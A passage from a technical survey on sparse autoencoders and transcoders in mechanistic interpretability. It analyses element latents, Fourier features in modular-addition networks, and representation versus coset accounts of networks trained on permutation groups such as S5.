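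When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs instead of a fixed number per input, found three, though it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU autoencoders also failed, as did Matryoshka autoencoders, whose dictionaries are nested inside one another. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of values kept per input, which leaves less room for other ways of representing the data.

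In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three types found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not reflect this difference.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested the older design, a ReLU with an L1 penalty. The data had 256 true directions in 64 dimensions, each active on one input in 32, with coefficients between 1 and 2. In some settings, some of the directions were paired, and one direction in each pair could appear only when its partner did, which also made it rarer. Plascencia trained 20 autoencoders in each of ten settings for 200,000 updates. Full recovery meant that each of the 256 directions had its own atom with a cosine similarity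 of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 autoencoders achieved full recovery, and none contained an atom that met the study's definition of merging two directions. Reconstruction was still almost perfect. The typical true direction had a best match between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. With 256 random atoms, the expected best match is about 0.34, so training had moved the atoms part of the way towards the true directions.

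The codes were also 10 to 28 times too dense. In one setting, an average input activated about 123 latents, compared with eight active features in the true code.

Alignment was best at an intermediate value of the sparsity penalty λ. With 256 latents and half the pairs nested, it improved as λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.003, where about 23 of the 256 directions had a match above 0.9. At λ = 0.01, no direction did. Dictionary size mattered more for exact matches. At λ = 0.001, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched directions from 0.1% to 3.6%, and five of the 20 larger autoencoders split at least one direction.

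Longer training isn't the answer, at least at λ = 0.003. After twice as many updates, the median best match there had risen only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then repeated the experiment over the full grid of 165 settings with ordinary minibatch training, which was about 64 times faster. None of these 3,300 autoencoders recovered the full dictionary or merged two directions, and no setting matched more than 4.6% of the directions on average. (A third of them had only 128 latents and could not have succeeded.)

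The two studies differ in too many ways to show that TopK is simply better than L1. When one of two features never appears without the other, a proof shows that the best dictionary merges them, but Plascencia's trained autoencoders never did. Plascencia notes that the cause could be the encoder, the larger number of features or the path of training. The element latents that minimise L1 in modular addition could be equally hard to reach, so the calculations in this section and the previous one may not predict what a trained autoencoder learns.

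To narrow down the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced a trained encoder in their synthetic experiments with a slower method that solves for the best code of each input separately. With the true dictionary, this method recovered the codes almost perfectly, even for combinations of features absent from training. With the dictionary the autoencoder had learned, it still fell short of this because the atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

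These benchmarks provide little evidence about whether an autoencoder would find Fourier features, because Fourier features differ from the synthetic ones in nearly every way that matters. Each synthetic direction is absent from at least 93% of inputs, so different inputs contain different subsets of the dictionary, whereas the waves are present on practically every input. The synthetic data also have more directions than dimensions, and each direction is uniquely determined. The waves need no superposition, and the directions that represent them can be rotated within their planes.

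Element latents resemble the synthetic features much more closely. They are 113 directions in ten dimensions, each present on fewer than 1% of inputs, with a positive coefficient. The problem is also easier than either benchmark, since exactly one direction is present at a time instead of eight or 20, and all are equally common. TopK achieved 99.9% under equal frequencies, which is a reason to expect it to learn one latent per sum with k = 1 and enough latents.

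## Hidden layers and transcoders

An autoencoder can learn element latents at a network's output because the activations there depend mostly on the sum. In the hidden layer, each neuron's value also depends on which two numbers produced the sum. A transcoder reads the layer's input, where a and b may not have interacted yet. If they haven't, the transcoder cannot learn element latents.

### How a hidden neuron responds to the sum

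A simple hidden neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency and applies a ReLU. If both waves have phase φ, and w = 2πk/p as before, the neuron's input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor depends on the difference and the second on the sum. On a clock face, with one cycle per 12 hours and φ = 0, the pairs (12, 12), (2, 10), (3, 9) and (6, 6) all have the same sum. They give the neuron inputs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, so it is active on the first two pairs and inactive on the others.

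For p = 113, each sum comes from 113 pairs, and the neuron is active on 56 or 57 of them unless the second factor is zero. Knowing only that the neuron is active therefore tells us almost nothing about the sum. The neuron's average value over the 113 pairs does depend on the sum. It is very close to (2/π)|cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| and ranges from about 0 to 0.64.

We calculate that the two original waves in a and b account for about 74% of the neuron's variance, terms in the sum alone for 11%, terms in the difference alone for another 11%, and mixed terms for 3%. The 11% is close to the 0.12 that *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* measured in trained ReLU networks modulo 31, so such a low figure is probably normal for ReLU neurons and not a sign of incomplete training. An autoencoder trained on the neurons would mostly reconstruct the separate waves in a and b.

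### Why a transcoder can't have element latents

Suppose first that attention is uniform, meaning it always gives a and b the same weight. The layer's input is then a function of a plus a function of b. A transcoder latent takes a weighted sum of that input and adds a bias, so its value before the ReLU also has the form f(a) + g(b).

For a given sum s, the pairs (a, s − a) use every value of a once and every value of b once. Adding up the latent's pre-activation over these pairs gives

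Σ_a [f(a) + g(s − a)] = Σ_a f(a) + Σ_b g(b).

The right-hand side doesn't contain s, so the total is the same for every sum. Now suppose that the latent is active exactly when a + b = c:

1. Its pre-activation is positive on every pair with sum c, so the total over those pairs is positive.
2. Its pre-activation is zero or negative on every pair with any other sum, so the total over those pairs is zero or negative.
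3. The two totals are equal, which is a contradiction.

So no single ReLU latent can be an element latent for the sum. The proof relies only on each a having exactly one partner b for a given result, which is true in every finite group. It also covers JumpReLU latents, because their learned threshold acts like a change in the bias.

TopK latents need a slightly different argument, because whether one is active depends on the others. Suppose one latent is active exactly on the pairs with sum c and another exactly on the pairs with sum d. The first must have the larger pre-activation on every pair with sum c, and the second on every pair with sum d. But the difference between their pre-activations again has the form f(a) + g(b), so it has the same total over the pairs with sum c as over the pairs with sum d, and that total can't be both positive and negative. A TopK transcoder can therefore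 have an element latent for at most one sum.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) add a linear path from the transcoder's input to its output and call the result a skip transcoder. This doesn't remove the limit, because the linear path also computes a function of a plus a function of b. Its average output is therefore the same for every sum, and the latents alone must still distinguish the sums.

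An autoencoder at the layer's output does not have this limit because it reads activations that have already passed through the ReLU neurons. If those activations depend only on the sum, the encoder constructed earlier gives one latent per sum. The transcoder has to do the neurons' computation itself and split it across several latents, as the layer splits it across several neurons.

A dictionary could also avoid sharing by acting as a lookup table with one latent per pair, but with 512 latents, the size Xu used, it could cover only 4% of the 12,769 pairs. A table covering every pair would need about 25 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, so it would hardly be a summary of the layer.

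Uniform attention also prevents a ReLU latent from being active for only one pair {a, b}, unless a = b. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the input, so there are only 6,441 distinct inputs, and the input for (a, b) lies exactly halfway between the inputs for (a, a) and (b, b). A ReLU latent that is inactive for both (a, a) and (b, b) is therefore inactive for (a, b) too. A TopK latent can be active for only {a, b}, because other latents can keep it out of the top k for (a, a) and (b, b).

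### When the network learns its attention

In a transformer with ordinary attention, the weight given to each number can depend on both numbers. When it does, the layer's input includes an interaction, a part that can't be written as a function of a plus a function of b, so the proof no longer holds exactly.

The interaction still limits what a latent can do. Let R(s) be the average, over all pairs with sum s, of the interaction's contribution to a latent's pre-activation. If the latent is active exactly on sum c, then its average value on c is at most R(c) − R(s) for every other sum s. The latent's selectivity must therefore come from the interaction, however large the rest of its input is.

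The dispute over clocks and pizzas is partly about the size of the interaction. If attention does some of the clock's multiplication, the layer's input already contains waves in a + b. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that networks with uniform and with learned attention both have pizza neurons in the first layer, while the clock's products appear in later layers and in the logits. If so, the assumption nearly holds at the first hidden layer even when the network learns its attention. But some neurons in ordinary transformers contain a wave in a + b before the ReLU, so the assumption is worth checking for each network. A researcher can check it by subtracting from the layer's input its average for each a and its average for each b, which leaves the interaction, apart from a constant.

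### The pizza network as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues showed, by running the network on every input, that the hidden layer of a pizza network turns waves in (a + b)/2 into waves in a + b. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) then explained how the neurons do this. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59, each with 512 ReLU neurons, and analysed one in detail. That model's key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22.

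The explanation starts from a relation between each neuron's input and output weights. A neuron whose input wave has phase φ adds to the logit for answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase. If a frequency had infinitely many neurons, with phases covering the whole circle, their contributions would add up to an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

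where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs, apart from the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which all the neurons of one frequency share. With a finite number of neurons, the network approximates the area under the curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's weights set its width, and the value of the integrand at the neuron's phase sets its height.

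In the network that Yip and colleagues analysed, doubling the input phases predicts the output phases with an R² above 0.99, and the rectangles reproduce the integrals with average errors of 3% to 5%. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Across those networks, the errors were below 10% for 295 of 358 key frequencies.

Yip and colleagues describe the phases as roughly uniform. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were drawn at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about equal to their average, so these neurons seem to be scattered roughly at random around the circle instead of evenly spaced.

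The integral doesn't account for the whole output. The pizza formula explains 86% of the variance in the logits, while the clock formula, which has no factor that depends on a − b, explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced this gap to a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. The second wave adds to the correct answer's logit when cos(w(a − b)/2) is close to zero, where the pizza method fails. It also makes element latents more feasible for an autoencoder at the output, because the activations there depend less on a − b.

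### Does the integration have parts to find?

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post from Apollo Research, proposed training sparse autoencoders on structures that researchers already understand. A commenter suggested the pizza network as a hard case and doubted that an autoencoder could capture it even in theory. Once we know the frequencies, the order of the neurons and two scaling constants, the integration scheme fixes almost everything else about the activations. They can otherwise vary only in how evenly the neurons divide the circle and where in each rectangle they evaluate the curve. The commenter asked what an autoencoder could find there, and no other commenter addressed the question.

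The objection holds for phases. Within one frequency, shifting every phase by the same amount gives an equally good set of rectangles, so the activations do not favor any particular phases for an autoencoder's atoms. The frequencies, however, are natural units, because most neurons belong clearly to one of them. A dictionary that separated the frequencies would have recovered real structure, even if it divided each circle arbitrarily.

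An autoencoder trained on the hidden neurons is unlikely to find even that much. In the idealised scheme, the part of the activations that follows the doubled phase accounts for only 9% of their squared length. The other 91% cancels when the output weights add up the neurons. The autoencoder would have to reconstruct that 91% too, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce only the layer's output.

A transcoder could also do so with few latents. Suppose it uses the same integration scheme with only five evenly spaced phases for each frequency. A clipped cosine contains a constant, the original wave and its even multiples. With five phases, the first multiple that would mix with the doubled wave is the eighth, which is only 1/21 as large as the doubled wave. The overall error is about 5%, similar to the trained network's error with over a hundred neurons per frequency. Four phases, 90° apart, would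 fail because doubling them gives only two opposite directions, which don't span the plane.

For four key frequencies this comes to 20 latents, with ten active on average. Every atom lies in one frequency plane and every latent responds to one frequency, so the dictionary would recover all the frequencies without splitting them. If a latent mixed two frequencies, its ReLU would produce products of their waves. The layer's output doesn't contain these products, so other latents would have to cancel them. Mixing doesn't create this problem for an autoencoder, so I expect a transcoder to have a better chance of learning Fourier features, although no one is known to have trained one on such a network.

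The choice of sparsity constraint should affect how many latents the transcoder uses. The L1 penalty is nearly the same for five phases per frequency as for a hundred, because the total activity stays constant while each latent's share shrinks. An L1 transcoder with 512 latents could therefore copy the network's 512 neurons. About half of those neurons are active on any input, so a TopK limit of 32 would rule out an exact copy but allow the 20-latent version.

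### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

In language models, many transcoder latents are near copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. These models use gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, so the comparison treats each neuron as two possible features.

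Two thirds of the way through the models, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of all latent activity but a much smaller share of the dictionaries. In four Gemma 3 models of increasing size, their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9% to 37.1% and their share of activity from 57.9% to 82.8%. They were much rarer in early layers.

Three further results suggest that the copies are the most reliable part of a transcoder, at least in the layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied most closely:

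- They compared the Jacobian of the transcoder (how its output responds to small changes in its input) with that of the real layer. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for everything else.
- They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, of which 10,500 were neuron features.
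- In TopK transcoders, the remaining latents often stayed near their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Neuron features had moved away almost completely.

The other latents are still useful. Transcoders reconstruct the layer's output better than a selection of its most active neurons does, and they are much better at detecting specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of phrases, the best transcoder latent's strongest activation in a body of web text fell on the phrase itself. The best neuron's did so for almost none of them. Paulo and colleagues had also found that transcoder latents were easier to explain than autoencoder latents. On Pythia 160M, in a test where a language model judges highlighted words against an explanation, accuracy was 85.4% for transcoders and 74.6% for autoencoders. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in autoencoders. But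 high accuracy on the explanation test doesn't show that a latent is new, since a copy of an interpretable neuron would also score well.

In modular addition, a copied neuron would usually pass the Fourier tests, because most neurons have a single frequency. So a transcoder could score well without revealing anything that a Fourier transform of the neurons' weights would miss. The similarity threshold wouldn't distinguish copied latents from others. With over a hundred neurons scattered around each circle, any frequency-pure latent that doubles its phase lies close to some neuron, and would count as a neuron feature whether or not it was copied. The number of latents is more informative. If twenty could reproduce the layer, that would simplify its 512 neurons, but several hundred would probably be the same neurons again.

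### Addition in a language model

Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't built for arithmetic. They started from work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who traced base-10 addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. These neurons write to a low-dimensional part of the output and fall into groups with different Fourier periods.

Copies of the 28 neurons appeared in three published transcoders and made up most of the latents that write to that part of the output. They were also the only ones among those latents with a strong effect on the answers. Removing their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. These transcoders did find periodic features that matter to the computation, but the features were already visible in single neurons. Some tilings may also be visible in single neurons. Of eight latents in Gemma 3 4B that respond to a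 particular position in a line of text, seven followed the response of a single neuron.

A network with periodic neurons can have latents that look like entries in an addition table. For example, a latent might be active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9. Waves that repeat every ten numbers, or a fraction of ten, can add up to a function that equals 1 when a number ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, and another combination can do the same for 9. If the layer's input keeps the two numbers separate, the latent can add these two functions and subtract a threshold of 1.5, so that the result is positive only when both endings match. Its activations would look like a lookup table even though its input weights combine waves.

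Such a table is also far more practical for ordinary addition than for addition modulo 113, because the last digits form only 100 pairs instead of 12,769. The averaging proof also applies to last digits. If the layer's input is a function of one last digit plus a function of the other, a single ReLU latent can represent "6 and 9", but none can be active on exactly the pairs whose sum ends in 5. A transcoder on that layer could therefore contain table entries for pairs, but latents for the last digit of the sum could appear only in a later layer.

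## Groups with subgroups and matrix-valued features

Addition modulo a prime is unusually simple. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, each frequency needs only a cosine and a sine, and the group has no subgroups except {0} and itself. None of this holds for S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Researchers have reverse-engineered many networks trained on S5, and they disagree about what the true features are.

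### Activations built from matrices

Suppose again that an activation depends on a single group element g, such as the product at the network's output or one operand at its embedding. For each irreducible representation ρ that the network uses, the activation contains every entry of the matrix ρ(g), each along its own direction:

x(g) = Σ_ρ a_ρ Σ_ij ρ_ij(g) u_ij.

The directions u_ij are orthonormal, and a_ρ is the amplitude of representation ρ. A d × d matrix has d² entries, so each representation fills a block of up to d² dimensions. For Z_p, frequency k corresponds to a 2 × 2 rotation matrix. Its four entries contain only one cosine and one sine, up to sign, so the block is the two-dimensional frequency plane.

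The matrix entries can't serve as the ground truth, because a change of coordinates turns ρ(g) into Qρ(g)Q⁻¹, which is the same representation with different entries. Similarly, a rotation within a frequency plane gives different waves. The block stays the same under a change of coordinates, and the vectors Σ_g ρ_ij(g)x(g), computed for every i and j, span it. The projection onto the block replaces P_k in the purity score.

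We can always choose coordinates in which the matrices ρ(g) preserve lengths. The squares of the entries of ρ(g) then add up to d_ρ for every g, so all the activations have the same length, √(Σ a_ρ² d_ρ). The earlier lower bound on L1 therefore applies unchanged, and a dictionary with one latent per distinct activation reaches it.

A network trained on S5 has 120 distinct activations if it uses a faithful representation, one that gives every permutation a different matrix. An example is the standard representation, whose 4 × 4 matrices permute five equidistant points in four dimensions. With amplitude 1, the inner product of two activations in this representation is 4 for the same permutation and at most 2 for different ones, so a ReLU encoder with a threshold of 2 can pick out a single permutation.

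With an unfaithful representation, several elements share an activation, and the sparsest code has one latent for each shared activation. S4, the group of permutations of four objects, has a two-dimensional representation that maps its 24 elements to only six different matrices. Each latent would be active on four elements, which form a coset.

Purity is a much weaker test here than in modular addition. The S5 network that *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examines in most detail uses two representations. These are the standard representation, with 16 dimensions, and the sign, which is 1 for an even permutation (one made of an even number of swaps) and −1 for an odd one. The standard block holds 93% of the embedding's variance, so an element latent's atom would have a purity of 0.93 and pass the 0.9 cut-off. About four in five random directions in the 17 dimensions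 that the network uses would also pass.

The latent's activity is more informative. After its mean is subtracted, a function that is non-zero on only one permutation has just 16/119 (about 13%) of its variance in the standard representation.

### The smallest permutation group

S3, the group of permutations of three objects, is small enough to work through by hand. Its six elements act on an equilateral triangle as three rotations (by 0°, 120° and 240°) and three reflections. In its two-dimensional representation, the matrices have the entries

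- (cos θ, −sin θ, sin θ, cos θ) for a rotation, and
- (cos θ, sin θ, sin θ, −cos θ) for a reflection,

with θ equal to 0°, 120° or 240°. The inner product of any rotation with any reflection is zero, so the two sets lie in perpendicular planes. Within each plane the three points form an equilateral triangle at a distance of √2 from the origin. The rotations are a subgroup and the reflections are its other coset, so the geometry separates the two cosets even though no feature for "rotation" is present.

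| Element | Inner product with x(0°) | The same, with a sign feature added |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 0° | 2 | 3 |
| Each other rotation | −1 | 0 |
| Each reflection | 0 | −1 |

The encoder needs no threshold, because only the element itself gives a positive value. Six element latents reconstruct everything with an L1 of √2, about 1.41.

A dictionary of three atoms can't reconstruct all six activations, but the L1 penalty still favours atoms that don't mix the cosets. One such dictionary has an atom for each rotation and none for the reflections, while another has three atoms that each point halfway between a rotation and a reflection. Both retain half of the variance, but with λ = 0.1 the average loss is 0.568 for the first and 0.595 for the second. The first has a lower loss because the penalty shrinks every active latent by λ, and the first dictionary has an active latent on only half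 of the elements.

Separation does not give one latent for each coset. The three rotation matrices sum to zero, so without a bias, a latent that reads only this representation and is active on one rotation must be inactive on at least one other. A single latent for all rotations requires the sign representation, which equals 1 on rotations and −1 on reflections.

### How a general latent falls silent

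If that sign feature is added to S3 with amplitude 1, an interpreter would like one latent for even permutations, one for odd permutations, and six that identify the element. Each input would then activate a sign latent with value 1 and an element latent with value 1.41, for an L1 of 2.41. But a single latent whose atom points along the whole activation, including the sign component, can represent the same input with value √3, or 1.73, which makes the sign latents unnecessary.

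The change can happen gradually. Suppose that the atom for the 0° rotation tilts by an angle θ towards the "even" direction. To keep the reconstruction exact, the element latent rises to √2/cos θ and the sign latent falls to 1 − √2 tan θ on that one element. Their sum is

√2/cos θ + 1 − √2 tan θ,

which decreases from the first degree of tilt until the sign latent reaches zero at about 35°. The sign latent is still active on the other two rotations, so this is absorption, as with the word "short" in the language model that Chanin and colleagues studied.

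A ReLU encoder can produce this exception exactly by computing two thirds of the sign feature minus one third of the inner product between the 0° rotation matrix and the current element's matrix. Before the ReLU, this equals 0 for the 0° rotation, 1 for the other two rotations and a negative number for every reflection. If the remaining atoms tilt as well, the sign latents are inactive on all six elements. The sign then fails the recovery test because no pure atom reconstructs it, although every element latent carries it.

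The same happens with parity in Z_12. Suppose the activation contains one circle of radius 1 at frequency 1, and a parity feature that is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Using one latent for parity and another for the position on the circle gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas using one latent for the number itself gives √2. The encoder can pick out each number because the number's activation has an inner product of 2 with itself and at most 1.5 with any other number's, reached by numbers two steps away. Larger groups of this kind can have several levels. In Z_12, for example, a number's remainder modulo 4 determines its parity, and the number itself determines its remainder.

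Z_p has no such levels when p is prime, because the size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, which leaves only {0} and all of Z_p. Each nonzero frequency places all p numbers at different points on its circle, so a number's position on one circle determines its position on every other. No true feature is therefore a broad category that another subdivides, though element latents can still replace wave latents.

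The analysis above concerns the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. Plascencia's autoencoders never merged nested features, although the objective rewarded merging. The general question is open even for the objective. Levine (2026), in the September survey *Math for AI Safety*, asks when every minimiser of reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty recovers the true directions, and when it instead merges features that occur together. Levine seeks an answer in terms of how sparse the features are, how much their directions overlap and how strongly their occurrences correlate. In S3 and Z_12 the correlation is as strong as possible, because the specific feature always determines the general one.

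### Matrices or cosets

So far the answer key for S5 has been its representations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use them in the following algorithm:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The ReLU neurons multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

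The trace of ρ(g) can't exceed d, and it equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. The correct answer therefore has the highest score, and no other answer ties with it if the representation is faithful. For Z_p, this is the clock algorithm.

Their main network had 128 hidden neurons and was trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of elements of S5. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Of the neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to the sign representation, and two were never active. A linear map recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer almost exactly.

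The matrices ρ(ab) of the standard representation account for only 11.3% of the variance of the network's neurons, about the same share as waves in the sum accounted for in our earlier calculation for modular addition. But removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 from guessing uniformly. Removing the parts that depend on a or b alone left the loss unchanged.

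In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of all 720 permutations of six objects, but reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron tests whether the product sends a particular object i to a particular position j. The permutations that do this form a coset of a subgroup that leaves one object in place.

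For one such neuron, the left and right permutations each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on their cosets. The two contributions cancel exactly when the product sends i to j, so a positive sum means that it does not. The neuron misses the cases where the sum is negative, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed. Together, the 25 combinations of i and j identify every permutation in S5.

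These neurons rule cosets out instead of detecting them because, by the averaging argument about transcoders, no neuron can be positive on exactly the pairs whose product lies in one coset.

Stander and colleagues support their account with several results:

- More than 99.2% of the neurons had values that clustered by coset for some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing the neurons that didn't cluster left accuracy unchanged.
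- Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons whose subgroups were of the same type but whose cosets differed, the average was about zero, even though such neurons often share a representation.
- Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which would let one neuron detect both signs, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

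They also found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, apart from the one-dimensional sign representation. They think the logits correlate with the traces because counting the cosets two permutations share gives nearly the same numbers.

The clustering is hard to explain with the matrix algorithm alone, because that algorithm doesn't require clustering. The absolute-value test is weaker evidence, because a modular-addition network kept 100% accuracy when He and colleagues made the same replacement, even though Z_p has no useful subgroups when p is prime.

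### An account that contains both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two descriptions fit together. Their central object is the ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ permute among themselves. For the standard representation of S5, the five evenly spaced points b₁, …, b₅ are a ρ-set. In the simplest case, the network has one neuron for each ordered pair of points b and b′, or 25 in all, and all of them share a vector a. For inputs x and y and a candidate answer z, each neuron contributes

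−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′).

The weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found, because every permutation that fixes b′ gives the same ρ(z)b′. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set in this way. The contributions of the 25 neurons sum to logits that depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is the right answer.

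To test how much the account explains, they turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy without trying every pair of inputs. Across 100 networks trained on S5, the average bound was 50.4%. It was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. A similar program based on cosets alone gave a bound of 0% for every network.

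That zero doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues say that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because their program may have assumed the worst more often than necessary. Wu and colleagues' own account fails for many networks. In some, the vector a differs between neurons, and in others, some of the pairs are missing. But all the networks they examined had both the representation property and the coset property. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset account can't be right, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the interventions are poor evidence for favoring the coset account over the matrix account.

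### Scoring a coset latent

The ρ-set also suggests a dictionary for S5 that lies between the blocks and the element latents. Give each pair of points an atom b_j b_iᵀ, which is a 4 × 4 matrix of length 1. For a permutation σ, the inner product of this atom with ρ(σ) is 1 if σ sends i to j and −1/4 otherwise. A ReLU without a threshold therefore gives a perfect coset latent. The reconstruction is exact, because

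ρ(σ) = (4/5) Σ_i b_σ(i) b_iᵀ.

The table compares this dictionary with two others, for the standard representation alone with amplitude 1. All the values are calculated.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Active latents | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element latents | 120 | 1 | 2 |
| Coset latents | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Signed axes in a random orientation | 32 | 16 | about 6.5 on average |

The coset dictionary has fewer atoms, fewer active latents and a lower L1 than the signed axes. A dictionary of 25 to 119 latents, or a TopK autoencoder with k = 5, may therefore be the best place to look for interpretable features of S5. In modular addition, by contrast, the L1 penalty favoured mixed axes over pure ones at intermediate sizes. For S6, the coset dictionary needs 36 atoms and the element dictionary needs 720, so an autoencoder with 512 latents has room for the coset dictionary but not the element dictionary.

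An autoencoder that learned this code would still differ from the network's neurons, each of which outputs the negative of a coset atom, consistent with its role in ruling that coset out. Reconstructing ρ(σ) from the 25 negative atoms alone takes 20 active latents, with an L1 of 16 if the active latents have equal activations.

These coset latents count as correct under both answer keys, because each atom lies in the standard block and each latent's activity, with its mean subtracted, lies entirely in the standard representation. The two keys give different results for most other subgroups. Stander and colleagues list 17 types of subgroup in S5, other than the trivial subgroup and S5 itself. A latent active on one coset of a subgroup has all its variance in a single representation for only three of these types.

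For example, some neurons in their networks cluster by the cosets of S3 × S2, the permutations that rearrange three of the objects among themselves and the other two among themselves. A latent that is active on exactly one of these cosets has 56% of its variance in one representation and 44% in another. If the network uses both representations with equal amplitude, the latent's atom is split evenly between their blocks. It then has a purity of 0.5 and no share above 0.8, so it counts as spurious under the tests based on representations, even though the latent has recovered a true feature under the coset account.

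Conversely, the trace of the standard representation lies wholly within one representation but isn't constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup, because it reaches its maximum only at the identity.

Wu and colleagues' account requires both properties, so it makes sense to score both and report the scores separately. A latent that fits only one key may still be useful, but anyone who counts it as a recovery should say which key it fits.

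### The answer key depends on the run

Two networks can also need different keys because they learned different representations. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random seed. Most learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard one, but some learned more. The two five-dimensional representations and the other four-dimensional one, which multiplies the standard matrices by the sign, appeared less often. The six-dimensional one never appeared. On average over seven groups, transformers learned fewer representations than networks without attention. The subgroups that Stander and colleagues found also varied between runs, though every network had neurons for the sign and for subgroups that fix one object.

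Wu and colleagues attribute these preferences to the size of each representation's smallest ρ-set. That set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for its sign-multiplied version, so a complete set of neurons needs 25 for the first and 100 for the second. Both representations are four-dimensional, so dimension doesn't explain the preferences. Ranking the representations of S5 by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often the networks learned them.

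This is only a tendency. Levine's list of open problems includes predicting which representations a network will learn, and with what probability, given the group and the network's width and weight decay.

For now, the key has to come from each network's own weights, at the checkpoint on which the autoencoder trains. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues learned the sign representation after about 250 passes through the data and the standard representation only after about 50,000. Some of their smaller networks learned the sign early, then replaced it with a larger representation late in training. The representations in the key also determine the size of the experiment. The sign and standard representations together fill 17 dimensions, and adding a five-dimensional representation raises the total to 42. An autoencoder without a bias then needs at least 43 atoms for exact reconstruction,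 instead of 18.

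## Methods that look for planes instead of single directions

The known Fourier features for modular addition are planes, but an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns single directions. Some researchers train an ordinary autoencoder and then group its latents. Others design the autoencoder to work with planes or larger blocks from the start. Both approaches have found circles in language models, but most of these methods fail on modular addition because every input contains all the circles at once.

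### Grouping latents after training

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog. A circle is irreducible, because one coordinate constrains the other however the axes are turned. Their search works like this:

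1. Train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activations.
2. Compare every pair of atoms by cosine similarity, and group the similar ones.
3. For each group, reconstruct the activations from that group's latents alone, skipping inputs where none of them is active.
4. Project the reconstructions onto pairs of neighbouring principal components (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on up to 5).
5. Score each projection with two numbers. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

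Step 2 depends on splitting, because neighbouring atoms on a split circle point in similar directions.

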